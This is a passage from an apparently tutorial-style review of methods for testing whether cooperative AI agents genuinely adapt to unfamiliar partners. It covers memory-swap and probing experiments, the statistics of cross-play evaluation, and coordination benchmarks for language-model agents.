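| Still and dish-averse | 2 | 1 |

In three of the six switches, CooT recovered within two episodes, when most of its five-episode history still came from the old partner. It may have detected the change quickly, or its old way of playing may have suited the new partner fairly well. Pairing a best response to the old partner with the new partner would test the second explanation. If that pair scores well, the swap didn't require much adaptation.

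### Removing or replacing the memory

In the three-route task, an agent without memory can copy its partner perfectly if the partner's last choice stays visible. If the players instead see each other's choice only once, after the first round, and learn nothing about their score until the end, an agent with memory still averages 4.33 points. An agent without memory copies its partner in the second round but has to guess after that, so it averages 2.33.

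The CooT paper also tested an imitating agent that remembered only the current episode. In the ring kitchen with several recipes, it earned 25 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 10 per cent for the version without memory and 50 per cent for CooT. Across all five kitchens, the averages were 40 per cent without memory, 42 with memory of the current episode and 57 for CooT, so memory within an episode made little difference in most of them. CooT also uses a different kind of network, which may account for some of its lead.

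A cook may need memory for reasons unrelated to its partner, such as knowing which pot it has just filled. The experimenter can therefore replace the agent's history instead of deleting it. In the three-route task, the agent could start with a record of an earlier game with the same partner, no record, or a record of a game with a partner on another route. An agent that copies the route in its record will match its partner in the first round with probability 1, 1/3 or 0, respectively. An agent with a fixed plan will match with probability 1/3 in all three cases.

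This test gives the same trained network the right history or the wrong one, so better training or cooking skill can't explain a difference between the two. Simply having a history can't explain it either, because the agent has one in both cases. The experimenter should look at the agent's first few actions, because a good agent will then notice that the history is wrong. An agent may also have a history and not use it, as the flat scores in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* suggest.

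### An agent that assigns its partner's jobs

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, combined several of these tests to find out whether an agent would learn to track its partner's abilities without being designed to. Their agent was a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, that it carries from one step to the next. The agent learned from rewards for soups, with some extra reward for intermediate steps early in training.

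The work consisted of two jobs, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Partners differed in how many steps they had to wait between actions in each job, so a partner might be quick with ingredients and slow at serving, or the reverse. The agent always waited two steps, and it had an extra action that set which job the partner was doing.

In training, each of the partner's two waiting times was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps. In testing, each was 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. Of the 25 possible pairs of test values, 4 contain only twos and threes, so they could also occur in training. The other 21 include at least one new value, but each new value is only one step from a training value. The test therefore shows that the agent copes with moderately unfamiliar speeds, but doesn't show whether it could cope with a new kind of partner.

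Mon-Williams and colleagues compared the agent with three controls:

- **No memory:** an ordinary network that responded only to what it could currently see.
- **One training partner:** a recurrent network that always trained with the same partner.
- **No influence:** a recurrent network that trained with all the partners but couldn't choose their jobs.

Across five small kitchens, the full agent delivered more soup than either the agent without memory or the agent trained with one partner. It also did better at giving partners the job they were faster at, as measured by the correlation between a partner's advantage at the ingredients job and the share of time the partner spent on that job.

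This correlation is better evidence of adaptation than the score is. An agent that looked only at the kitchen might send its partner to serve whenever a soup was ready. A slow server would then spend longer serving, because each soup would take longer to deliver. That rule would keep partners on their slow job, the opposite of what the full agent did.

For the swap test, the researchers trained another agent with partners whose speeds changed in half of the episodes, at a random point in the middle part. They then tested it in three kitchens with a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving for the first 300 of 600 steps, after which its speeds reversed. Soup production dropped at the change and then recovered in all three kitchens. The agent had its partner mostly handle ingredients before the change and mostly serve afterwards.

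A plan that changed the jobs at step 300 regardless of the partner could produce the same pattern. The agent had little reason to learn such a plan, since changes came at unpredictable times in training or not at all. Still, a designer repeating the test should run it in both directions and include episodes without a change. The agent had also practised with changing partners, and one trained only with constant partners might not recover.

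### Reading the hidden state

A *linear probe* is a simple program for predicting some fact from a network's internal numbers. For each possible answer, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. The researchers train the probe after the agent has finished learning, so it doesn't change how the agent plays.

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) used this method on agents that had to spread out over several landmarks. A probe predicted the other agents' final positions more accurately from an agent's first hidden layer than from its raw observations. But agents trained in the usual way had favourite landmarks, so a probe could often do well by giving the same answer every time. The researchers had to change the training to remove these preferences. Similarly, a probe that always answers "first route"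 is right 80 per cent of the time in the three-route task with the lopsided mix.

Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded hidden states from games with 46 partners and trained probes to predict each partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner. They were most accurate for the full agent, less accurate for the agent trained with one partner, and least accurate for the agent that had no influence.

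The researchers conclude that an agent is more likely to keep track of its partner when it can act on what it learns. But taking away the agent's influence also changes what it can observe. An agent that assigns jobs can move its partner back and forth and see it do both. The partner of the agent without influence changed jobs only once, halfway through, so during the first half of the episode the agent had little evidence of how fast its partner was at the second job. To separate these explanations, the researchers could feed the same recorded games to all the networks and then compare the probes.

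They also tested each probe on new games with the partners it had trained on, so a probe could do well by recognising the 46 individual partners and remembering their speeds. A stricter test would use partners the probe had not trained on. Comparing the agent with an untrained network that received the same observations would also make the test stricter, because a fast partner moves more and any network with memory may retain some trace of that.

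### Why readable information may go unused

The agent trained with one partner had never needed to tell partners apart, but its hidden state contained more information about their speeds than that of the agent without influence, which had trained with the full range of partners. The one-partner agent delivered less soup than the full agent and matched jobs to abilities less well. So a probe can find information about a partner that the agent makes little use of.

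*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed a way to test whether a network uses such information. The researchers find the direction in the hidden state that carries the information and remove it. For a hidden state h and a probe direction w of length 1, the new state is

h − (w · h)w

which has the same value along w whatever the partner is like. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, it probably wasn't using what the probe found. If it does change, the removal may have damaged something else. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore compares the effect with that of removing random directions. With the original removal method, random directions had the larger effect in two of three language tasks. With two more precise methods, they never did.

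*Activation patching* replaces the information instead of removing it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes removal as testing whether the information matters to the output, and patching as testing whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. In the kitchen, an experimenter could record the agent's hidden state in a game with a fast server and copy the part that encodes the server's speed into a game with a slow one. If the agent then tells the slow server to serve, the agent is using that information.

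This is much like giving the agent another partner's history, except that the experimenter can leave the rest of its memory unchanged. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a milder version as future work, in which an agent starts a game with its final hidden state from an earlier game with the same partner. If it does better than an agent that starts without a stored state, the stored state is useful. A third group that starts with the state from a game with a different partner would show whether the benefit is specific to the partner.

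After such a change, the experimenter has to let the game continue. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one altered action changes the history on which both players base their later decisions. An agent that assigns the wrong job once might correct itself at the next step and deliver just as many soups, or the mistake might disrupt the whole episode.

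Zhang and colleagues looked for a link between stored information and behaviour without altering the network. They paired their agents with partners saved early, midway or late in training. A probe of an agent's hidden state could identify the partner's training stage, and its accuracy improved during the episode. It could not do this for an agent trained only with copies of itself. The probe also roughly estimated human players' skill. The people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with the game on average.

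To see whether the agents acted on this, the researchers collected 8,000 episodes with partners at each stage and picked out situations that had come up more than ten times with all three. They then calculated how much the agent's choice of action depended on the partner's stage in each situation:

I = ⅓ Σ KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s))

Here π(a | s, z) is how often the agent takes action a in situation s with a partner at stage z, and π̄ is the average over the three stages. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is zero if the agent acts the same way with partners at all three stages, and about 1.58 bits if it always takes a different action at each stage.

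The dependence was greater than chance for every agent in all five original kitchens. For example, an agent in Coordination Ring was carrying an onion when one pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, it tended to use the nearer pot, presumably because the partner would reliably add the last onion. With an unskilled partner, it was more likely to go to the farther pot and complete a soup itself.

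This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, but the agent may have been responding to something else in its memory, such as a plan already underway that it usually starts only with skilled partners. Patching the hidden state in those same situations would test this directly.

### Agents that could not see their partner

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained "blind" agents that received only their own position, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. The partner handled ingredients, and the agent could no longer assign the partner jobs. Partners differed in how often they acted at random, and the six test partners ranged from never to always.

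The blind agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for blind agents that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to model their partners using only their own experience and the reward.

The scores could have other explanations. A blind agent without memory has no record of whether it has already been to the pot, so its score of 1.08 probably has more to do with cooking than with adapting to a partner. The agent that trained with one partner had also encountered fewer of the situations a clumsy partner creates. Its lower score might come from this lack of practice, as with the self-play agents in the old kitchens.

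A better comparison would be with a blind agent that follows the best fixed plan, such as doing all the work itself. The researchers could also take a blind agent that has been working with a reliable partner and replace its memory with one from a game with an erratic partner. If the agent then takes over more of the work, its memory must contain information about its partner that affects its behavior.

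### Skill, preference and command

The partners in Mon-Williams and colleagues' study differ in skill, and in the main experiment the agent assigns their tasks. A partner that is fast at serving will still handle the ingredients if told to. So the agent has to work out what each partner is good at, but it never has to notice and adapt to a partner's own way of dividing the work.

The result also depends on the agent's own speed. When the researchers made the agent faster, it settled on a strategy that ignored its partner's abilities, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn at all. The value of adaptation was large enough only within a certain range of speeds.

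A designer could combine this set-up with hidden preferences by letting the partner refuse a job it dislikes. The designer could also assign jobs at random during testing, so that the agent can't influence who does what. If the full agent still delivered more soup than the agent trained with one partner, part of its advantage would come from something other than knowing who should do which job.

### Tracking a partner's strategy

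*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of TALENTS (Team Adaptation via Latent No-Regret Strategies), and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* gives a fuller account. The agent has a separate component for inferring what its partner is doing, so the researchers could disable part of that component without changing the rest of the agent.

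They built the agent in four steps:

1. They recorded several hundred games between simulated cooks.
2. They trained a network to compress 50 steps of a cook's play into eight numbers, from which it had to predict the cook's next 50 actions. Cooks who work in similar ways get similar numbers.
3. They used a standard clustering method to sort these lists of numbers into groups, which serve as strategies. In the kitchen called Open, the best division had 11 groups.
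4. They trained the agent with partners generated from each group, and told it which group its partner came from.

In play, nobody tells the agent the group. It gives every group an equal weight at first and uses each to predict the partner's next action. If group c gave probability p to the action the partner then took, its weight w is multiplied by p^η, where η controls the speed of learning. The weights are scaled to add up to 1, and then each becomes

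(1 − α)w + α/K

where K is the number of groups. This last step, called *fixed share*, takes a fraction α of the total weight and spreads it equally over all the groups. The agent then plays the response it learned for the group with the most weight.

Without the last step, fixed share, the weights take longer to adjust to a new partner the more actions they have already counted. Suppose two groups start with equal weight, and each action by the partner doubles the weight of the right group relative to the wrong one. After ten actions, the odds are 1,024 to 1. If the partner then changes, it takes ten contrary actions just to make the odds even, and if the change comes after 1,200 actions, it takes 1,200 contrary actions.

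With α = 0.4, the value the researchers used, the favoured group's weight never rises above about 0.69. After a change of partner it falls to 0.52 and then 0.41, so the other group leads after two actions. The drawback is that old evidence fades quickly, so the estimate describes the partner's recent actions, which don't always reflect a lasting preference.

Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner at step 1,200 of 2,400 with one that had a different preference. They compared TALENTS with an otherwise identical static version without fixed share. The static version failed to update its estimate and earned less in the second half, which they attribute to an "irrecoverably strong bias" towards the original partner.

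Both versions use the same trained responses, so better cooking can't explain the difference. But the static version was stuck with a wrong guess, which can be worse than ignoring the partner. In the three-route task, the agent that copies only the first choice never matches after the swap, while a fixed plan still matches a third of the time. The comparison therefore shows that updating a guess helps, but not whether guessing is better than ignoring the partner.

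A test with different numbers of groups comes closer to measuring that. In Open, an agent with a single group, which can't distinguish between partners, averaged 651 points, compared with 866 for the agent with 11 groups. The 215-point difference is at best a rough estimate of what the 11-group agent gains by telling partners apart, because an agent with four groups averaged only 620 and changing the number of groups also changes an agent's training partners.

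The table gives average scores with 12 unfamiliar partners that had their own preferences. GAMMA also uses a network to generate its training partners but doesn't sort them into strategies. The single policy trained directly with the original population. All three used training partners with hidden preferences.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
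| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS clearly leads in Open, but it does about as well as the single policy in Ring and worse in Forced Coordination. The researchers suggest that training with many unhelpful partners gave TALENTS too little reward in Forced Coordination. An agent that can identify its partner's strategy still has to learn a good response to it.

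### The study with 119 people

The researchers then recruited 119 people online. Each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, with TALENTS, GAMMA and the single policy in random order. The agents acted at about human speed. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS higher than the single policy for how smoothly the team worked and how much they trusted the agent, but its lead over GAMMA on these ratings was not significant.

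The researchers left out inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging by the published statistics, about 85 people remained in the analysis of scores and just over 60 in the analysis of ratings.

The study is good evidence that people do better with TALENTS than with the two other agents, but much weaker evidence that they do better because it tracks its partner, since nobody played with the static version or with an agent that had only one group. The people could also adapt, and a more capable agent may be easier to adapt to. Repeating the study with the static version would be informative, especially if the experimenters asked people to change how they work halfway through.

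### Matching tests to explanations

Each test rules out one explanation for a high score, so a designer may need several. The last column shows which result would count against that explanation.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed plan happens to suit the partners | Swap in a partner that needs a different response | The agent changes its behaviour to suit the new partner |
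| The agent makes one early guess and can't revise it | Swap the partner late in the episode | The score drops and then recovers |
| The agent changes its behaviour at a set time | Vary the time and direction of the swap, and include episodes without one | The behaviour changes only after a swap, and in the right direction |
| The agent responds only to what it can see now | Remove its memory of the partner | It does worse with unfamiliar partners |
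| Any history improves its play | Give it the history of a different partner | It does worse than with the right history, and its first actions suit the wrong partner |
| It is just a better cook | Take away its means of responding to the partner | Its lead over a non-adapting agent disappears |
| Its memory records the partner's type but doesn't affect its actions | Remove or replace that part of the hidden state and continue the game | Its actions change as predicted, and removing random directions has less effect |
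| The partner did the adapting | Use a partner that keeps its preference whatever the agent does | The pair still succeeds |

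## How many partners are needed to rule out luck

An agent can pass a test by luck if the experimenter uses too few partners, and playing more episodes with the same partners doesn't solve this. In the sparse three-route task, where only a match in the last round counts, a fixed plan always ends on the same route and the partner never leaves its own. Over 100 episodes with that partner, the agent succeeds every time if the two routes match and fails every time if they don't. If the three partner types are equally common, a fixed plan tested with one partner has a one-in-three chance of a perfect record.

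### Why episodes don't count as evidence

If the 100 episodes were independent, each with a one-in-three chance of success, the chance of a perfect record would be about 2 in 10⁴⁸. But they aren't independent, and treating them as if they were is a mistake statisticians call *pseudoreplication*. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one run of a wireless network, which count as only one experiment. It recommends reducing each independent run to one number before calculating any statistics. In a test of adaptation, that number is the agent's average score with one partner.

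Suppose a fixed plan plays 100 episodes with each of ten partners whose types are chosen at random. Its success rate with any one partner is either 0 or 1, with a variance of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The standard error of its average success rate is therefore √(2/9 ÷ 10), or about 15 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would understate this as 1.5 points.

The same thing happens with real data. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, analysed 425 games of Hanabi played by 95 pairs of people. Played cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints would predict. The 95 per cent interval ran from 25.3 to 27.0 with games as the unit, and from 24.1 to 28.3, 2.5 times as wide, with pairs as the unit.

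### Ten partners and twenty attempts

With ten partners of random type, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equally likely line-ups. A fixed plan matches exactly eight partners in 45 × 2² = 180 of them, because there are 45 ways to choose the two that don't match and each can take either of the other two routes. It matches exactly nine partners in 10 × 2 = 20 line-ups and all ten in one. The chance of at least eight matches is therefore 201/59,049, or 0.34 per cent.

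If an experimenter tries 20 such agents, each with its own ten partners, and reports the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0034)²⁰, or about 6.6 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of partners, with a pass mark of 80 per cent.

| Random partners | Matches needed | Chance that one fixed plan passes | Chance that the best of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
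| 1 | 1 | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 4.5% | 60% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.34% | 6.6% |
| 15 | 12 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Testing all 20 agents with the same ten partners is safer. At most one route can have eight or more of the ten partners, so the chance that at least one fixed plan passes is 3 × 201/59,049, or about 1 per cent, however many agents the experimenter tries.

These figures depend on the mix of partner types. If 80 per cent of partners take the first route, an agent that always takes it has a 68 per cent chance of matching at least eight of ten partners.

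### Choosing partners instead of drawing them

An experimenter who knows the partner types can remove this kind of luck altogether. With four partners on each route, an agent that always ends on the first route succeeds with exactly 4 of the 12, and so does an agent that always ends on the second or third. Every fixed plan scores exactly one third, and trying 20 of them changes nothing. (A plan that picks its last route at random scores one third on average but could do better in a single episode per partner. Extra episodes do help to rule that out.)

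Three partners, one on each route, would be enough to catch an agent that follows a fixed plan. A kitchen task needs more because partners of the same type also differ in other ways. Suppose an agent fails with a fifth of the cooks who prefer tomatoes. The chance of seeing no failure with n of these cooks is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 per cent with three cooks, 11 per cent with ten and 4 per cent with 14. An experimenter who wants a 95 per cent chance of catching a weakness this common needs 14 partners of each type.

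### When training decides the types

The experimenter often doesn't know the types in advance, because trained partners pick up their habits partly by chance. Researchers call each training run a *seed*, after the number that sets its random choices. If an experimenter trains four pairs of the swerving robots, and left and right are equally likely, all four pairs will swerve the same way one time in eight. The cross-play table will then show no crashes. With eight pairs, this happens one time in 128.

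Less common habits are easier to miss. If a fifth of training runs produce a certain habit, the chance that none of the sampled seeds produces it is 41 per cent with four seeds and 17 per cent with eight. When habits differ, cross-play scores fall into clusters, one for partners with compatible habits and others for partners whose habits clash, and a small sample may leave out a whole cluster.

In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained only 30 Hanabi agents, ten with each of three methods, but ran nine million games, 10,000 for each of the 900 possible pairings. An agent's score rose almost linearly with how often its new partner would have chosen the same action as its training partner, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. An agent can therefore do well with a new partner because that partner happens to resemble its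 training partner.

One remedy is to train many partners, group them by their cross-play scores, and test with equal numbers from each group. Sriraman and colleagues used a similar method to choose training partners. In a matching game where some conventions emerged much more often than others, they drew a convention at random, then a partner that followed it. This raised the trained agent's score by up to 40 per cent when test partners were spread evenly over the conventions. But grouping can't supply a habit that no training run produced.

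### Pairings that share an agent

Eight agents make 28 different pairs, but the pairs' scores aren't independent, because one weak agent lowers the score of all seven pairs that include it.

Political scientists have the same problem when they study pairs of countries. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, point out that a new leader in one country may affect its relations with every other country. In their simulations, methods that ignored such links grossly understated the error.

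Suppose each agent has a certain skill, and a pair's score is the sum of its members' skills. An experimenter who treats every entry in the table as independent will calculate a standard error about 3.3 times too small with four agents and 4.3 times too small with eight. Adding agents reduces the true error, but it reduces the calculated error more, because the number of entries grows faster than the number of agents.

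Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) propose a simple solution in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*: use each agent in only one pair. Eight agents then give four pairs, and the experimenter can calculate the error from those four scores in the usual way. Forkel and colleagues ignore the randomness of individual games because their program can play 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second.

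Training is much slower, at more than 40 hours for a single two-player Hanabi agent, so Forkel and colleagues used the ordinary calculation for their main results. Their four agents averaged 24.45 in cross-play, with a standard error of 0.02, while the previous record was 24.30. If the standard errors of both scores were 3.3 times too small, the lead of 0.15 would be only about twice its standard error.

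Using each agent in only one pair gives a fairer estimate of the error but discards data, since the average of the full table is also unbiased and usually more precise. With enough agents, the experimenter can keep the full table and use Aronow and colleagues' correction for pairs that share an agent. They found it reliable with roughly 50 to 100 units (countries or agents), but few cross-play experiments have that many.

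### Cross-implementation cross-play

Zero-shot coordination is meant to work between agents that different teams build separately, but researchers usually test it with several seeds of one program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined whether testing this way is adequate. They wrote 22 versions of other-play, the method that discourages arbitrary conventions, varying details such as network type, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. They trained each version with eight seeds, making 176 policies, to play Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi.

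They discarded 11 versions whose self-play scores averaged below 5. They then compared pairings within each remaining version with pairings across versions, which they call *cross-implementation cross-play*.

| Pairings | Average score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within a version | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Across versions | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Wolski and colleagues conclude that ordinary cross-play is a reasonable substitute for the more demanding test. The difference is tiny, but these intervals are also consistent with a loss of about 0.3 points, or 7 per cent.

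They used Forkel and colleagues' estimator, pairing each seed once per version. Within the 11 versions, this gives 44 separate pairs. Across versions, it gives 440 pairings, but each seed appears in ten of them, once for every other version. The across-version interval is about a third as wide as the within-version interval, which is roughly what we would expect if the calculation treated all 440 pairings as independent, so it is probably too narrow.

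In one of the versions Wolski and colleagues kept, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. A full table would have 28 pairs, and 18 of them (64 per cent) would include at least one weak seed. They warn that this share is disproportionate, but pairing each seed once at random affects the same share on average. The estimator therefore doesn't protect the average from weak seeds, though it does give a more accurate estimate of the error.

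The experiment covers one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. The same team wrote all 22 versions, so the versions probably differ less than programs by separate teams would.

### What filtering does to the claim

Because weak versions were discarded, the results show only that versions of other-play work together if each already works with itself. Half of the 22 versions didn't meet that condition, so if two teams each picked one at random, both would have a working version a quarter of the time.

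The filter is still reasonable, because a team can check its own self-play score before its agent plays with unfamiliar partners. Filtering by cross-play score, however, would remove the failures that the test is meant to count. Experimenters should set the threshold in advance and report how many versions failed it.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar filter for a different reason. It scores each AI model only on tasks it can complete alone, so that a failure in a team reflects poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability. The drawback is that models are scored on different tasks, and a weaker model may get an easier set.

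Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, found that Off-Belief Learning agents averaged 23.80 points in Hanabi with one another but 3.80 with 40 agents trained by four self-play methods, with standard errors below 0.1. Testing them with more seeds of Off-Belief Learning wouldn't reveal this drop.

Some of those 40 partners were easy for nearly every tested agent, and others were hard for nearly all. An experimenter comparing two agents should therefore use the same partners for both and calculate the difference in their scores with each partner. The best two methods in the study averaged 15.95 and 15.64 with standard errors of about 3, so the averages alone don't show which is better.

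### What to fix in advance and report

Choosing the best of several results after a test inflates it, even when no one means to mislead. Fukushima and Puphal stopped Hanabi agents from making eight kinds of play, one kind at a time. Blocking one kind seemed to raise the score slightly, and the score was 0.25 points higher than with plays blocked at random.

Fukushima and Puphal then wrote down what would count as success and repeated the test with new decks and three agents. All three agents had to show an advantage over random blocking, and at least two of the three intervals had to exclude zero. Only one interval excluded zero, the pooled advantage was 0.12 points, and the rise in score disappeared. They called the outcome inconclusive and said their first estimate was larger because they had picked one result out of eight.

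Forkel and colleagues took a similar precaution. After finding the training setting with the best cross-play score, they trained new agents with it and reported those agents' scores.

Intervals can also leave out the variation between partners. In the ROTATE experiments, Wang and colleagues tested agents with 9 to 13 partners for 64 episodes each, and calculated intervals over three or six training runs of the tested agent. These intervals show how much the score might change if the researchers trained the agent again with the same method, but not how much it might change with other partners.

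A report on a test of adaptation should therefore include:

- the number of partners of each type, with equal numbers where possible, and the agent's score with each type;
- the number of seeds for the tested agents and for the partners, including those that the experimenter discarded, and the rule for discarding them;
- an interval calculated by repeatedly drawing partners at random from the test set, with replacement and separately for each type, and recalculating the average each time. If the claim is about a training method, the experimenter should also redraw the tested agent's seeds;
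- the pass mark, the main comparison and the number of agents tried, with the first two fixed before testing. If the experimenter picks the best agent, its final score should come from new partners.

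## Testing language-model agents

A language model may have learned about a game in training, and two copies of a model have learned the same things. Suppose two copies play the three-route task and both see the routes listed in the order A, B, C. If each copy always picks the first option on a list, they will match in all five rounds without either responding to the other's choices. If the experimenter shuffles the list separately for each copy, the same habit will produce a match in only one round in three on average.

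Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, found this effect in a real model. Two copies of the model had to choose the same target at each step. With ReAct, a standard prompt that asks the model to reason and then act, they completed 97 per cent of episodes when both saw the targets in the same order, but none when one copy saw the list in reverse.

Shuffling the order of the labels may not be enough if agents prefer one of them. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes groups of agents that had to agree on a name. When each agent saw the names in its own order, agreement took longer, but several models still converged on the same name.

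A model may also recognise a famous game and play it the way its training text describes. To make this less likely, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) replaces the usual names of the moves with colours. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) swaps the payoffs between two labels, which shows whether a model chooses by label or by payoff.

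An agent's prompt can instruct it to adapt, which is the behavior being tested. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) uses a game in which two players earn more when they describe a picture in similar words. One prompt gives the agent "a strong preference for aligning with their partner", so an agent that copies its partner's wording is following an instruction. Such prompts are more useful for building partners, since telling an agent to keep to its own wording produces a stubborn partner.

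### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied a game in which ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50. The group succeeds when the guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents hear only "too high" or "too low". They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are.

Suppose the target is 207 and there are ten agents. If every agent guesses 20, the total is 200, and if every agent guesses 21, it is 210. Agents that all make the same guess will go back and forth between these totals forever. To reach 207, their guesses have to differ, for example with seven guessing 21 and three guessing 20.

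Riedl compared three prompts:

- **Plain** gives the rules and the history, and advises the agent to guess the midpoint of the range that remains.
- **Persona** adds a character, such as an engineer who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind** adds a character and asks the agent to consider what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

With 200 groups per prompt, the success rates did not differ significantly. Riedl therefore examined how the agents' guesses depended on one another, using *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Two things have *synergy* if together they provide information that neither provides alone. For example, if a light is on exactly when two switches are in different positions, you can work out whether it is on by looking at both switches, but looking at only one gives you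 no information.

One measure is pairwise synergy, the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide only when taken together. A second tests whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' individual guesses do when their contributions are added up. A third measures how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and how much they improve on the best pair among them.

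Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. The first shuffle exchanges guesses among the agents within each round, so the totals stay the same but no agent keeps a consistent role. The second keeps each guess with its agent but disrupts the timing. The main text describes shifting agents' histories in time to break their alignment, while the appendix describes reordering short blocks of rounds for all agents together. Reordering the blocks keeps guesses from the same round together, so it is a weaker test of links between agents. It would also disrupt the pattern of agents that each searched alone.

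About 32 per cent of groups had significantly more pair synergy than the shuffled data, compared with the 5 per cent we would expect by chance. The group measure was significant in only 3.5 per cent of groups, which is below the chance rate. It was still highly significant when the evidence from all the groups was combined, but the result for pairs is more convincing.

Significant pair synergy appeared in 18 per cent of groups given the theory-of-mind prompt, compared with 37 per cent with the plain prompt and 44 per cent with the persona prompt. But only with the theory-of-mind prompt did three agents' guesses reliably predict the group's next error, and the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair. This prompt also produced the most consistent differences between agents in how high they guessed or how they changed their guesses.

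Riedl repeated the analysis with other estimates of information and with only the first 10 or 15 rounds, since successful groups stop early. In the strictest check, Riedl removed the behaviour of simulated agents that each search for the midpoint and ignore the others. These agents receive the same feedback, so their guesses move together without coordination. When Riedl also divided guesses into three levels instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups had significant pair synergy beyond this baseline. But when Riedl removed each agent's steady trend instead, the plain and persona groups had significant pair synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not. Riedl attributes the reversal to sparse data and considers the simulated agents the better baseline, but the evidence about which prompt produces synergy is still fragile.

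Groups of three other capable models solved between 51 and 75 per cent of games, depending on the model and prompt. One of them, Qwen3, often got stuck reasoning in circles about what the others might be doing, and Riedl had to tell it to repeat its last guess when this happened.

The study is evidence of dependence between agents that chance does not explain, but it doesn't show that an agent adapts to a partner's hidden preference. An agent that hears "too low" can't tell whether its partners guessed low or the target is high, so it could compensate for nine partners that tend to guess low without discovering that they do. An experimenter could fix this by announcing the target and replacing the nine partners with scripts whose guesses never change. Only the partners' total would then be unknown, and an agent could find the right guess within six rounds by repeatedly halving the range of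 possible guesses.

### Copies that block each other

Yuan and colleagues call the problem of identical agents the *symmetry trap*. Their benchmark, DivvyBench, gives two agents ten steps to take eight targets. The agents choose at the same time and can't send messages. In the Competitive setting, an agent takes a target only if the other doesn't choose it. In the Cooperative setting, both must choose the same target to take it. The Mixed setting has both kinds of target.

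The Theory of Scene method asks each agent to work out from the visible scene how the team should divide the work, and then to do the part that fits its label, "Leader" or "Follower". With these labels and no randomness in the model's output, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B completed every Competitive episode. Without the labels they completed 0.7 per cent, because the copies had no way to choose differently from each other. They collided, made the same change of plan and collided again.

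Asking each copy to predict what the other will do doesn't reliably help. If each expects the other to take the first target, both may switch to the second. The predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time in the Competitive setting, compared with about 92 per cent in the Cooperative setting, where agents already did well without predictions.

The score also depends on the partner. The same ReAct agent completed 41 per cent of Competitive episodes with a copy of itself, but 97 per cent with an agent that predicts its partner. When the two kinds of agent swapped positions, they completed 74 per cent.

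DivvyBench needs a random baseline. Two agents that choose at random in the Competitive setting pick different targets with probability 7/8 when eight are left, then 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2. They need to pick different targets four times in ten steps, and would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. That is almost as good as Theory of Scene's 99.3 per cent and far better than the six other methods, which scored 41 to 73 per cent. But Theory of Scene also completed every Cooperative episode, which random agents would almost never do.

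A fixed plan would do just as well. Both agents could take Cooperative targets from the top of the list, and for Competitive targets the Leader could start at the top and the Follower at the bottom. If both agents know this plan, the value of adaptation is zero in these two settings. Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since hiding the partner's past actions did not significantly lower Theory of Scene's success. These agents coordinate by reasoning in the same way, as agents trained by other-play do.

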